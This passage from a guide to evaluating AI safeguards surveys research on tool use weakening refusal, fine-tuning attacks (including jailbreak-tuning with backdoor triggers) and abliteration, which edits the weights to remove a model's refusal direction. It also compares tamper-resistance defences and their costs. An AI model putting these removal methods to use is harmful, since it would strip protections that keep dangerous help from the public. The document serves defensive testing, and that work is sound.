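An agent usually works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text on three safety benchmarks, and found that they refused harmful requests less often when they used tools. The paper suggests that the harmful intent becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. Showing the model the original request and image again before its final answer partly restored refusal. A test that stops after the first step would miss this failure.

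Some scaffolds also split a task between several copies of a model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared direct API calls with three scaffolds on six models, using 60,112 scored evaluations. Two scaffolds, one that alternates reasoning with action and one with several agents, each lowered average safety scores by 0.8 percentage points. The third, which divides a question into parts and combines the answers, lowered the average by 7.3 points. Much of this drop may come from the format, because dividing multiple-choice questions left most of the copies without the answer options.

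The effects varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the dividing scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These figures are not bypass rates, because Gringras measured bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal of harmless requests, not compliance with harmful ones. The differences are still a good reason to test each model in each scaffold instead of applying an average correction to its chat score.

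Splitting a harmful task also makes it harder to grade, since each part may look harmless. Cartagena and Teixeira cite work in which individually harmless tool calls combined into harmful sequences more than 90% of the time. They score each call separately, which could miss such a sequence, so the evaluator also needs to grade the finished task.

### Results with and without the outer layers

In the Opus 4.6 example, the extra safeguards reduced the success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Both figures are useful because the first measures the model's resistance without the safeguards and the second measures what an attacker would face in the product.

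Suppose two configurations both have a bypass rate of 3% with filters on, but with filters off the rate is 30% for the first and 5% for the second. The first depends heavily on its filters, so a new way around them could raise its bypass rate to 30%. With only the 3% figures, the developer would not know which configuration to fix first.

Outer layers may also leave the model's behaviour unchanged. When Cartagena and Teixeira added software that blocked forbidden calls, the models attempted them about as often as before, although the study could have missed an effect smaller than 10 to 13 percentage points. With the neutral prompt, the software reduced how often protected data appeared in the answers by 6 to 31 points. A developer who saw only this reduction might think the models had become more cautious.

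An outside evaluator usually needs the developer's help to test a model without filters. For single answers, the developer can record both the model's answer and whether the filter would block it in the same run, as long as the filter doesn't stop the model before it finishes. Agent tasks need separate runs with and without filters, because blocking one step changes all the later ones.

### Choosing which combinations to test

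Cartagena and Teixeira planned 17,496 runs covering every combination of their settings, and paid about $120 in API fees. With fixed prompts and automatic scoring, an evaluator can often afford to test every combination. Adaptive searches and human testers cost far more per configuration, so an evaluator using them has to choose which configurations to test.

A hosted model with three possible system prompts, three reasoning levels, three ways of offering tools, and either a new or a continued conversation has 54 combinations of settings. The nine in the table include every pair of settings at least once.

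| | System prompt | Reasoning | Tools | Conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | Low | None | New |
| 2 | None | Medium | Visible, single reply | New |
| 3 | None | High | Agent loop | Continued |
| 4 | Developer's | Low | Visible, single reply | Continued |
| 5 | Developer's | Medium | Agent loop | New |
| 6 | Developer's | High | None | New |
| 7 | Attacker's | Low | Agent loop | New |
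| 8 | Attacker's | Medium | None | Continued |
| 9 | Attacker's | High | Visible, single reply | New |

Row 7 can reveal a weakness that appears only when low reasoning is combined with an agent loop. The nine rows can miss a weakness that needs three particular settings at once, so the evaluator should also test any combinations an attacker would obviously prefer, and the main products exactly as the developer sells them. After finding a weak configuration, the evaluator can change one setting at a time to find the cause.

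The evaluator should test every configuration with the same requests, so that differences in the results don't come from some requests being easier or harder than others. The attacks may need to change, though. A jailbreak developed in chat may fail in an agent loop only because nobody has adapted it, so the evaluator should plan to do some new searching for attacks in each configuration.

### Testing the worst configuration again

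Suppose the evaluator adds three products to the nine rows and tests all 12 configurations with 50 requests each. Unknown to the evaluator, every configuration has a true bypass rate of 2%, or one request in 50 on average. The chance that a given configuration shows at least three bypasses, a measured rate of 6% or more, is about 7.8%. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 12 does so is:

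> 1 − (1 − 0.078)¹² ≈ 62%

The evaluator would then probably report a bypass rate for the worst configuration that is three times the true rate. Each configuration also has about a 36% chance of showing no bypasses, so at least one of the 12 almost certainly will, and the developer could advertise that configuration's measured bypass rate of zero.

The evaluator should therefore test the worst configuration again on 200 fresh requests. A true bypass rate of 2% would produce eight or more bypasses only about 5% of the time, while a true rate of 6% would do so about 92% of the time. The evaluator should estimate the configuration's bypass rate from the new requests alone, because the results on the first 50 were the reason for choosing it.

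Retesting only the worst configuration can miss a real weakness. A configuration with a true bypass rate of 6% has about a 19% chance of producing at most one bypass in the first 50 requests, and it would then look like an ordinary 2% configuration. If the budget allows, the evaluator should retest the worst three or four, along with any configuration that other evidence suggests is weak, such as an agent loop with an attacker's system prompt.

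## Testing with fine-tuned copies

The tests described so far change only the model's input. In a fine-tuning test, the evaluator trains a copy of the model further, sends the same harmful requests to the copy and the original, and compares their answers.

### Why training removes refusal and leaves knowledge in place

A fine-tune that removes a model's safety training has relatively little to undo, because the model learns to refuse late in training and from far fewer examples than it needed to acquire its knowledge. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that attackers often fine-tune a model to stop it refusing rather than to teach it anything harmful, because it already knows a lot about many harmful tasks. Samyak Jain and colleagues concluded in 2023 that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's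 capabilities and leaves them unchanged (quoted in O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, *Deep Ignorance*, 2025).

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts how Xiangyu Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety training in 2023 by fine-tuning it on ten purpose-written examples, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attack worked on Llama 2, an open-weight model, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted one. Both models are long out of date, but the same paper cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were still enough to remove safeguards.

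Harmless training data can also weaken refusal. If a company tunes a model on its customer-service records, the training rewards only helpful answers, never refusals. The weights that produce refusals also serve other purposes, so changing them to improve customer service may accidentally weaken refusal. O'Brien and colleagues saw a similar effect with circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. It rapidly stopped working after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text.

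Even training meant to make a model safer can weaken its refusals. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a defence meant to erase weapons-related knowledge and stop fine-tuning from restoring it. On a general set of harmful requests, the undefended Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers 22% of the time. The first published version with TAR did so 58% of the time, and the second 32%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may have forgotten its earlier refusal training while learning the defence.

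Evaluators should include a copy fine-tuned on harmless data even if the claim is only about attackers, because this is one of the easiest attacks to carry out. The attacker needs no harmful examples, and a provider that screens training data would find nothing to reject.

### Hosted services and open weights

A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the customer's training data, refuse the job, test the tuned copy before releasing it, and filter its answers. Nobody can do any of this for a downloaded copy. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by whether they act before release, during fine-tuning, or afterwards. Defences that act during or after fine-tuning need somebody in control of the process, so they mainly suit hosted services. An open-weight developer has to build its defence into the weights before publishing them.

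Hosted services can't rely on screening alone, because researchers have found ways to make harmful training data look harmless, such as by mixing a small share of it into ordinary examples. The evaluator should submit training sets through the real service with every check running, and record what happens at each stage. Suppose the evaluator submits 20 sets and the provider rejects 15. Of the five tuned copies, the worst writes harmful answers to 60 of 100 requests, and the provider's output filter stops 51 of those. The other nine get through, so the bypass rate for that copy is 9%.

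If the developer also publishes the weights, the rate for a downloaded copy is at least 60% and may be higher, because an attacker can use the 15 training sets that the provider rejected.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open-weight releases misses the more fundamental problem, since fine-tuning can also break hosted models. The 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo is evidence that hosted fine-tuning is risky, but not that it is as risky as open-weight access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models. It also warns that attackers may use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar hosted ones. If a developer offers both kinds, the evaluator should therefore try attacks found on the open model against the hosted one.

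### Designing the test

| Choice | What to include | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Harmless text, openly harmful examples and, for hosted services, harmful examples disguised to pass screening | The defence may resist only the data its designers expected |
| Budget | Several sizes, up to the limit in the claim | A defence that merely delays the attack looks permanent |
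| Random seeds | Several runs of every attack | One unlucky run looks like a robust safeguard |
| Settings | Different training software and schedules, and changes to all the weights or only a small added set | The defence may work against one way of training |
| Prompt format | At least two ways of asking the test questions | Knowledge looks erased when the model still has it |
| Capability check | A general test before and after tuning | A ruined model looks like a dangerous one |

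Papers usually state the budget in training steps, each of which updates the weights once using a small batch of examples. Steps are a poor unit for comparing studies, because the number of examples per step varies and each step takes more computation on a larger model. The evaluator should also report the number of examples, the processor time and the price.

A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples, so the same attack can succeed with one seed and fail with another. If an attack breaks a defence in 30% of runs, an evaluator who runs it once will probably see the defence hold. With five independent runs, the chance of at least one successful attack is about 83%.

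Testing the copy at several points during training also helps, because an attacker can stop when the model complies with most requests and still works well. An evaluator who tests only the final copy may miss that point. *TamperTest*, a 2026 testing framework, tracks the model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning for a similar reason and combines the measurements into a single score.

An attacker would keep the most harmful copy from all these runs, so the evaluator should report the worst result as well as the average. But the worst of 40 scores is probably inflated by luck, so the evaluator should retest that copy on new requests, as with the worst product configuration.

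### Why a defence can pass one test and fail the next

In their 2024 study, Qi and colleagues re-tested two published defences for open-weight models. The first, Representation Noising (RepNoise), trains the model so that its internal response to harmful questions resembles random noise. Its designers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents the second defence, TAR, as the first method to be robust under the red-teaming considered in the paper. TAR's designers ran 28 attacks, most of them fine-tuning with different settings, and claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps.

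Qi and colleagues first changed only the random seed. The RepNoise designers had kept the training examples in a fixed order, so repeating their attack would always have given the same result. With the order shuffled, the most harmful of five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one in two of the settings tested. For TAR, Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks and measured the results with a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, where guessing scores 25%. TAR's designers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and one raised accuracy to about 45%. Over five runs, each attack's highest accuracy was above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

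The attacks also succeeded more consistently against both defences when they ran on a widely used public training program instead of the designers' own code. The RepNoise model became as vulnerable as the undefended one.

TAR seems to have resisted some attacks by making the start of training unstable. The first few updates were so large that they probably damaged the model, which then scored badly on the test. When Qi and colleagues adjusted the schedule to keep the early updates small, training went smoothly and the knowledge returned. Athalye and colleagues had found the same kind of weakness in defences for image classifiers. TAR's designers had reported that training only a small set of added weights largely broke the defence, but they did not emphasise this result in their security claims.

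The way the evaluator asked the questions also affected the result. The first version of TAR scored about 25% on the biology test in the test's usual format, which suggested that the model had lost the knowledge. Without any retraining, it scored above 45% on the same questions when they were put in Llama 3's ordinary chat format and people or another model read the full answers. A second version of TAR fixed this weakness, but it often answered basic questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on school-level mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model.

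Qi and colleagues recommend making narrower claims about such defences rather than dismissing them as useless. They compare these claims to the rating of a safe that can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer might claim that a model still refuses harmful requests after customers' ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, up to a stated number of examples. An evaluator could test that claim thoroughly, but could not try every possible change to the model's weights.

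### TamperBench

Before 2026, defence papers used different attacks, measures and settings, so readers couldn't compare their results. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to run the same tests on every model. They chose 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B with a published defence built in.

The nine attacks range from ordinary adaptation to deliberate removal of safeguards. The table shows how harmful the models became on average, measured with StrongREJECT on a scale from 0 to 1.

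| Attack | What the evaluator changes | Mean harmfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | Training examples that combine harmful answers with a jailbreak that sets the model's aims against each other | 0.84 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, all weights | Openly harmful examples | 0.82 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, small added set of weights | Openly harmful examples | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | Harmful answers tied to a trigger | 0.79 |
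| Multilingual fine-tuning | Harmful examples in other languages | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style | Harmful answers tied to a style of writing | 0.76 |
| Embedding attack | The model's internal values while it answers, without retraining | Comparatively mild on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Harmless fine-tuning, all weights | Ordinary examples | Still above the untuned model |
| Harmless fine-tuning, small added set of weights | Ordinary examples | Still above the untuned model |

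For every pairing of a model and an attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful copy that lost no more than 10% of the original model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. A model that started at 50%, for example, could fall to 45%. Without this limit, they sometimes ended up with copies that were too damaged to be useful. Qwen3 8B fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers selected only for harmful answers.

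The rule can still misclassify borderline copies. The researchers used 560 questions, which for a model scoring 45% gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, nearly as large as the 4.5-point drop the rule allows. Using the same questions before and after tuning should reduce the error somewhat. MMLU-Pro is also only one test, but when scores on it fell by at least 10%, scores on four other tests, including mathematics and coding, usually fell by that much too.

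All 21 models failed, each reaching a harmfulness score above 0.74 under its worst attack within the capability limit. Like the risk scores in FORTRESS, these scores are averages over answers, not attack success rates.

The study found that jailbreak-tuning was usually the most severe attack. The version with competing objectives scored highest on 14 of the 21 models, but on average it scored only 0.02 higher than plain harmful fine-tuning. An evaluator with a small budget would probably learn nearly as much by starting with plain harmful fine-tuning.

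Hossain and colleagues also tested whether later training makes a model harder to tamper with. They compared base models, which have had only the first stage of training, with versions that developers had trained further. In the Qwen3 family, the further-trained versions were usually less harmful after an attack. The 4-billion-parameter version had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base model. In the Llama 3 family the opposite was true, apparently because the further-trained models gave better answers to harmful requests while refusing about as often. A model can therefore score higher because it is more capable, even if it is no less likely to refuse.

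The third finding is that defences built in before release mostly fail. Of the five ready-made versions, TAR reduced the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that gap came from the model not following the answer format, but most came from wrong answers. Since StrongREJECT scores also rise with answer quality, part of TAR's apparent protection may be lost capability.

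The researchers then applied seven defences to three models. On two of the models, four defences changed average harmfulness under malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 from the undefended level. Two other defences cut the Llama models' general scores to between 7% and 9%, but the attacked copies still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

Some defences did better against a weaker attack with little training and only 2% harmful examples. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3 8B's harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, the tuned defences still left scores of 0.82 or more. The weaker attack somewhat resembles what an attacker could do through a hosted service that limits training and screens out most harmful data, so Booster might help there even though it offers open-weight models little protection.

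Larger models were no safer in a small follow-up. Harmful fine-tuning raised Llama 3 70B to 0.93 and Qwen3 32B to 0.86, both above their 8-billion-parameter counterparts. But TamperBench tested only defences that rely on refusal, and most of its attacks involve training. Kuo and colleagues found that two defences, including TAR, also fail without any fine-tuning, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues for the same reason that fine-tuning tests alone are incomplete.

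### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer can make a stronger safety claim about an open-weight model if the model never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full set of text and others on a filtered version. The filter flagged documents with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and restored those it classified as safe. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

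The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on biology papers related to threats. The attack ran for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models withstood it far better than models protected by circuit breaking. Earlier defences had survived several hundred steps at most. Training on harmless data did not restore the knowledge either, as expected if the models had never learned it.

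This result depends partly on how the team measured knowledge. A model can score 46% on the original biology test by always choosing the longest of four answers, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also used a version of the test in which the model rates each answer separately. These precautions make the low scores more believable. But the models were small, answered only short questions, and scored just 50% on the original test before filtering. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a large model that can work out a missing fact by reasoning.

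The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, and they did well on an open-book test that gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and open-book access together. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can give the model the right document could also read it unaided, which limits how much the model adds. This is less reassuring for harder tasks, where a novice may need help understanding a document or combining several. The open-book questions didn't test for this kind of help, because the team designed them to be trivial for a non-expert with the passage.

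A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, questions how much protection 10,000 steps represents. It estimates that the attack costs about $200. If hardware and training methods keep improving at recent rates, the cost of a given attack would fall by a factor of about 4.2 a year, or 74 over three years. For a safeguard to still cost $10,000 to break in three years, it would have to cost about $740,000 to break today. If only hardware improved, by a factor of 1.4 a year, it would have to cost about $27,000 today, which is still more than 100 times $200.

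However, the filtered models withstood the $200 attack, so restoring their knowledge by fine-tuning alone would cost at least that much. Nobody has measured the actual cost, which could be much higher. For the combined attack with open-book access, $200 was apparently enough. According to the post, no published study has measured how tamper resistance changes with model size. Larger models cost more to train per step, but they may need fewer steps because they learn more from each example.

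The post's other main argument is that tamper resistance can't be worth more than the cost of training a similar model from scratch, and that cost is also falling. It therefore presents these safeguards mainly as a way to gain time for other defences. The post acknowledges that its forecast of falling costs is uncertain, but a tamper-resistance claim should still have an expiry date.

### Measuring what an attacker could make of the model

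The other way to support a stronger claim is to assume that refusal will fail and measure what the model can then do. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) addresses whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyber attacks. In biology, "High" means the model would give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The card also addresses whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

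In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars to spend on computing and could collect specialist data, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded a copy of the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly 0% while preserving its general capabilities. They then trained one copy to do biology with a web browser and another to solve hacking challenges.

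On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The copy fine-tuned for biology scored above the human expert baseline. A developer who tested only the released version could have mistaken its refusals for a lack of knowledge.

The biology copy scored one point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's leading hosted models, on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. On outside tests by SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and scored about three to five points higher than another open-weight model, DeepSeek R1, with browsing. The copy was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI considered o3 below the "High" level, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was too.

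The cyber copy improved little. The original had never refused the hacking tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly. None of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Attackers can retry, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of professional-level challenges. That many attempts may be practical when searching public code for flaws, but would attract attention on a live system.

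The study provides good evidence about gpt-oss at its release, because few attackers have OpenAI's training methods or budget. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models. Doing so would probably have made gpt-oss look less exceptional, so leaving it out makes OpenAI's conclusion about the added risk more cautious. However, the study might have missed some danger because the training dataset was small, the scaffolds were simple, and OpenAI did not try restoring the biology text it had removed from the pretraining data.

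OpenAI's filtering seems to have achieved little. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet with its refusals removed, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model for which OpenAI had not reduced those datasets. This result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset still leaves the model many chances to learn a fact, and O'Brien and colleagues had removed far more. The two teams also tested different things, since most of OpenAI's biology tests involve solving laboratory problems rather than recalling facts.

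A worst-case study also becomes outdated in a way that a test of a hosted model need not, because the weights stay in circulation and attackers in later years will have better training methods and scaffolds and more data. Wallace and colleagues add that comparing each release only with existing open models can hide a dangerous trend. If ten releases in a row each raised the best score by three points, every developer could call its own contribution small, although together they would have raised the score by 30 points. Evaluators therefore need to compare each release with a fixed danger level as well as with other models.

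Smaller teams can run a cheaper version of the test. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* removes refusal by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, or by suppressing refusal inside the model. It then measures the model's knowledge, compliance and writing quality. FAR.AI multiplied accuracy on dangerous biology questions by the compliance rate, and compared the result before and after removing refusal for Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The difference grew with model size, since the larger models knew more and complied once the safeguards were gone.

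Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives a convenient single score but hides which of the two changed. A model with 70% accuracy that complies with 10% of requests scores 7%, the same as one with 10% accuracy that complies with 70%. Fine-tuning away refusals could make the first model far more dangerous but would help an attacker much less with the second. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy and compliance separately. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports that public disclosures gave no sign that open-weight developers were comprehensively testing their models after removing safeguards. OpenAI published its study of gpt-oss a month later.

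### What fine-tuning attacks cost

In an independent evaluation from April 2026, an expert red-teamer used fine-tuning to remove most refusals from a much larger open-weight model, Kimi K2.5. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, this took less than $500 of computing and about 10 hours, and reduced refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5%. Before any tuning, Kimi had similar dual-use capabilities to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but refused fewer requests about weapons. Some of the researchers belonged to a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which competes with Kimi's developer, so it would be useful for an unconnected team to repeat the evaluation.

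| Test | Reported effort | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 | Ten examples; under $0.20 through OpenAI's service | Safety training compromised |
| Filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models, 2025 | 17 hours on two processors; about $200 by a later estimate | Most knowledge stayed out of reach without open-book access |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | An assumed computing budget of millions of dollars | Refusals near 0%; capability judged below "High" |
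| Kimi K2.5, 2026 | Under $500 and about 10 hours of expert work | Refusals fell from 100% to 5% |

These figures cover different things. The Kimi budget was for removing refusal. OpenAI's much larger budget also covered attempts to make gpt-oss more capable, and its study doesn't give a separate cost for removing refusal. The $0.20 covers the training but not the time spent writing the examples or finding an attack that worked. For Kimi, 10 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour would cost $1,000, twice the spending limit for computing.

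An evaluator testing an open-weight model that relies on refusal can reasonably start by assuming that a few hundred dollars of computing will remove the refusals. The evaluator can check this with a short fine-tuning run, and should spend most of the remaining budget finding out what the tuned copy can do.

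## Testing with abliterated checkpoints

Abliteration removes refusal by editing the model's weights directly, whereas fine-tuning removes it by training the model on new examples. An evaluator with the weights should run both tests, because a defence that withstands one may fail the other.

### What the edit changes

As a model reads a request, each of its layers updates a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. This list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to traits of the text or of the model's upcoming answer. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) traces abliteration to a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who compared the average point for harmful requests with the average point for harmless ones in 13 chat models. The direction between the two averages controlled much of the models' refusal.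 Adding it made the models refuse, and suppressing it made them refuse less.

Abliteration changes the weights so that the layers write little or nothing along the refusal direction. This is like deleting the east-west coordinate from a map, so that a town 3 km east and 4 km north of the centre is recorded only as 4 km north. The model can still represent the subject of a request, and most of its knowledge about that subject, along the other directions.

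Researchers disagree about whether refusal depends on one direction or several. Young cites some studies that found several distinct refusal directions and others in which a single direction was enough to control refusal. Some newer methods remove several directions. Another kind uses optimisation to adjust the weights, without looking for a direction, until the model processes harmful requests much as it processes harmless ones.

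The test takes little compute. On a single high-end processor, Young's automated searches for a good edit to models with 22 to 32 billion parameters took a median of 18 minutes with direction-based methods and 81 minutes with an optimisation-based one. The evaluator needs example requests but no harmful answers, so they don't have to write or store a training set of dangerous instructions.

### Whether the model would not answer or could not

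When a model refuses a request, testers can't tell what it could have done. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight programming model, to rewrite safe Python code so that it contained a common database vulnerability. They then repeated the requests with abliterated copies, which refused almost none of them.

| Model size | Original refuses | Abliterated copy produces the vulnerability |
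| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion parameters | Almost never | 25–48% |
| 7 billion | 5% or 73%, depending on the set of programs | 89–90% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 88–97% |

Refusal rates alone would make the smallest model look the most dangerous and the largest the safest. With refusal removed, the smallest model failed more than half the time because it couldn't do the task, while the largest nearly always succeeded.

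Carleo and colleagues accepted an edited copy only if it refused at most 5% of a separate set of harmful prompts, so the low refusal rates resulted partly from this selection. The success rates are more informative, although the task was fairly easy because the prompt described the flaw to introduce. The researchers manually checked only code flagged by at least one of three scanning tools. Any flaw that all three tools missed counted as a failure, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher.

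Young cites another study in which removing a refusal direction greatly increased unsafe compliance, from 10% to 47%, but barely improved the model's score on a security task, from 0.46 to 0.50.

### Defences designed for fine-tuning

In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues tested whether defences against fine-tuning also protect against abliteration. They applied five published defences to Llama 3.1 8B and attacked each version by fine-tuning and by abliteration. The five were TAR, RepNoise, Booster, Vaccine and SEAM. Vaccine prepares the model for small disturbances to its internal values, and SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. The table also includes their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART).

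| Defence | Fine-tuning succeeds | Abliteration succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM with ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Booster lowered the success of fine-tuning to 71.8% but remained vulnerable to abliteration. All five published defences reduced fine-tuning success, though RepNoise reduced it by less than a percentage point, and none came close to stopping abliteration. The defences make it harder to train harmful behaviour into a model, but abliteration doesn't require such training. Because abliteration only removes refusal, it should not restore knowledge that a developer filtered out before training, though Kuo and colleagues did not test filtered models.

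ART repeatedly abliterates a temporary copy of the model during training and adjusts the model so that even this copy is less likely to give harmful answers. On its own, ART lowered the success of abliteration by 34 points but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave the best protection overall, but fine-tuning still succeeded 43.0% of the time and abliteration 67.0%, and an attacker with the weights can use either. ART can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. The share refused rose from zero to 11% on a Gemma model with a billion parameters.

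The abliteration rates apply to a persistent attacker. Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 different edits on each model and counted a request as answered if any edited copy answered it. In one test of SEAM, the full set of edits succeeded on 73% of requests. A single edit chosen at random succeeded on 4%, and one chosen because it had worked on other requests succeeded on 58%. An evaluator who made one arbitrary edit would probably have concluded that SEAM worked.

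TAR's result is less certain than it appears in the table. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, abliteration got past TAR on only 26% of requests from the same benchmark, compared with 83.0% in the table. The two experiments used different graders, and success rates for SEAM and the undefended model were also higher in the second. The model also lost a lot of general knowledge under TAR, scoring 47.4% on a standard test against 68.0% for the undefended version, so some of its harmless answers may reflect lost ability, as in TamperBench.

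Other teams have designed defences specifically against abliteration, and Young cites some large reported gains. One plants decoy directions to mislead the attacker's search, which cut an attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. But hiding the refusal direction may not help against an optimisation-based edit, which doesn't depend on finding it. Young recommends testing such defences against both direction-based and optimisation-based edits.

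### Whether newer models are harder to alter

The developer of one optimisation-based method claims that direction-based edits often fail on the latest models. Young tested this claim in November 2026 on five pairs of older and newer models. For each model and method, an automated search tried 100 edits and kept one. An automated judge then counted how many of 972 new harmful requests the edited copy still refused. The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points.

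| Older and newer model | Originals | After direction-based edits (average) | After an optimisation-based edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

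Only Olmo 3.1 became clearly harder to alter, and only with direction-based edits. This was the only change larger than the expected variation between runs under both of Young's estimates. Mistral Small 3.2 refused far more than its predecessor before editing, but the edits removed the difference. Gemma 4 kept slightly more of its refusals than its predecessor after direction-based edits, but far fewer after the optimisation-based one.

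The evidence on Qwen is weaker than it looks. Both newer Qwen models already refused more before editing, which accounts for most or all of the increase after direction-based edits. The 34.4-point increase comes from one run per model, and repeated runs can differ a lot. When Young repeated all ten searches on the smaller Qwen pair with a new random seed, refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and the 14.2-point increase in the last row disappeared.

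The choice of requests also affected the comparison. The newer Gemma's refusal rate was 4.7 points higher than the older one's overall, but this increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code, on which the rate rose by 49.3 points. On the other 772 requests, the rate fell by 6.8 points.

One of the direction-based edits failed on Gemma 4, which refused 89.3% of requests before the edit and 90.1% after it. The optimisation-based edit reduced refusals to 0.6%. An evaluator who had tried only the first edit would have reported that the model was highly resistant. Young therefore recommends using at least one method of each kind, with two or more random seeds, requests from more than one source and at least two automated judges.

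Even Olmo 3.1's resistance applies only to the edits that Young tried. Young also tested eight abliterated copies that other people had published. One of them, a copy of Olmo 3.1, kept its average capability scores within a point of the original's and refused 0.7% of the requests, compared with 10.8% for Young's best copy. A modest search can therefore show that a model is easy to alter, but failing to find an effective edit is weak evidence that the model is hard to alter.

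### Damaged copies

An edit strong enough to remove refusal can damage other abilities. An earlier comparison by Young, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), found that mathematics scores changed by anywhere from a gain of 1.51 percentage points to a loss of 18.81, depending on the tool and the model. The largest loss was more than a quarter of the model's original score.

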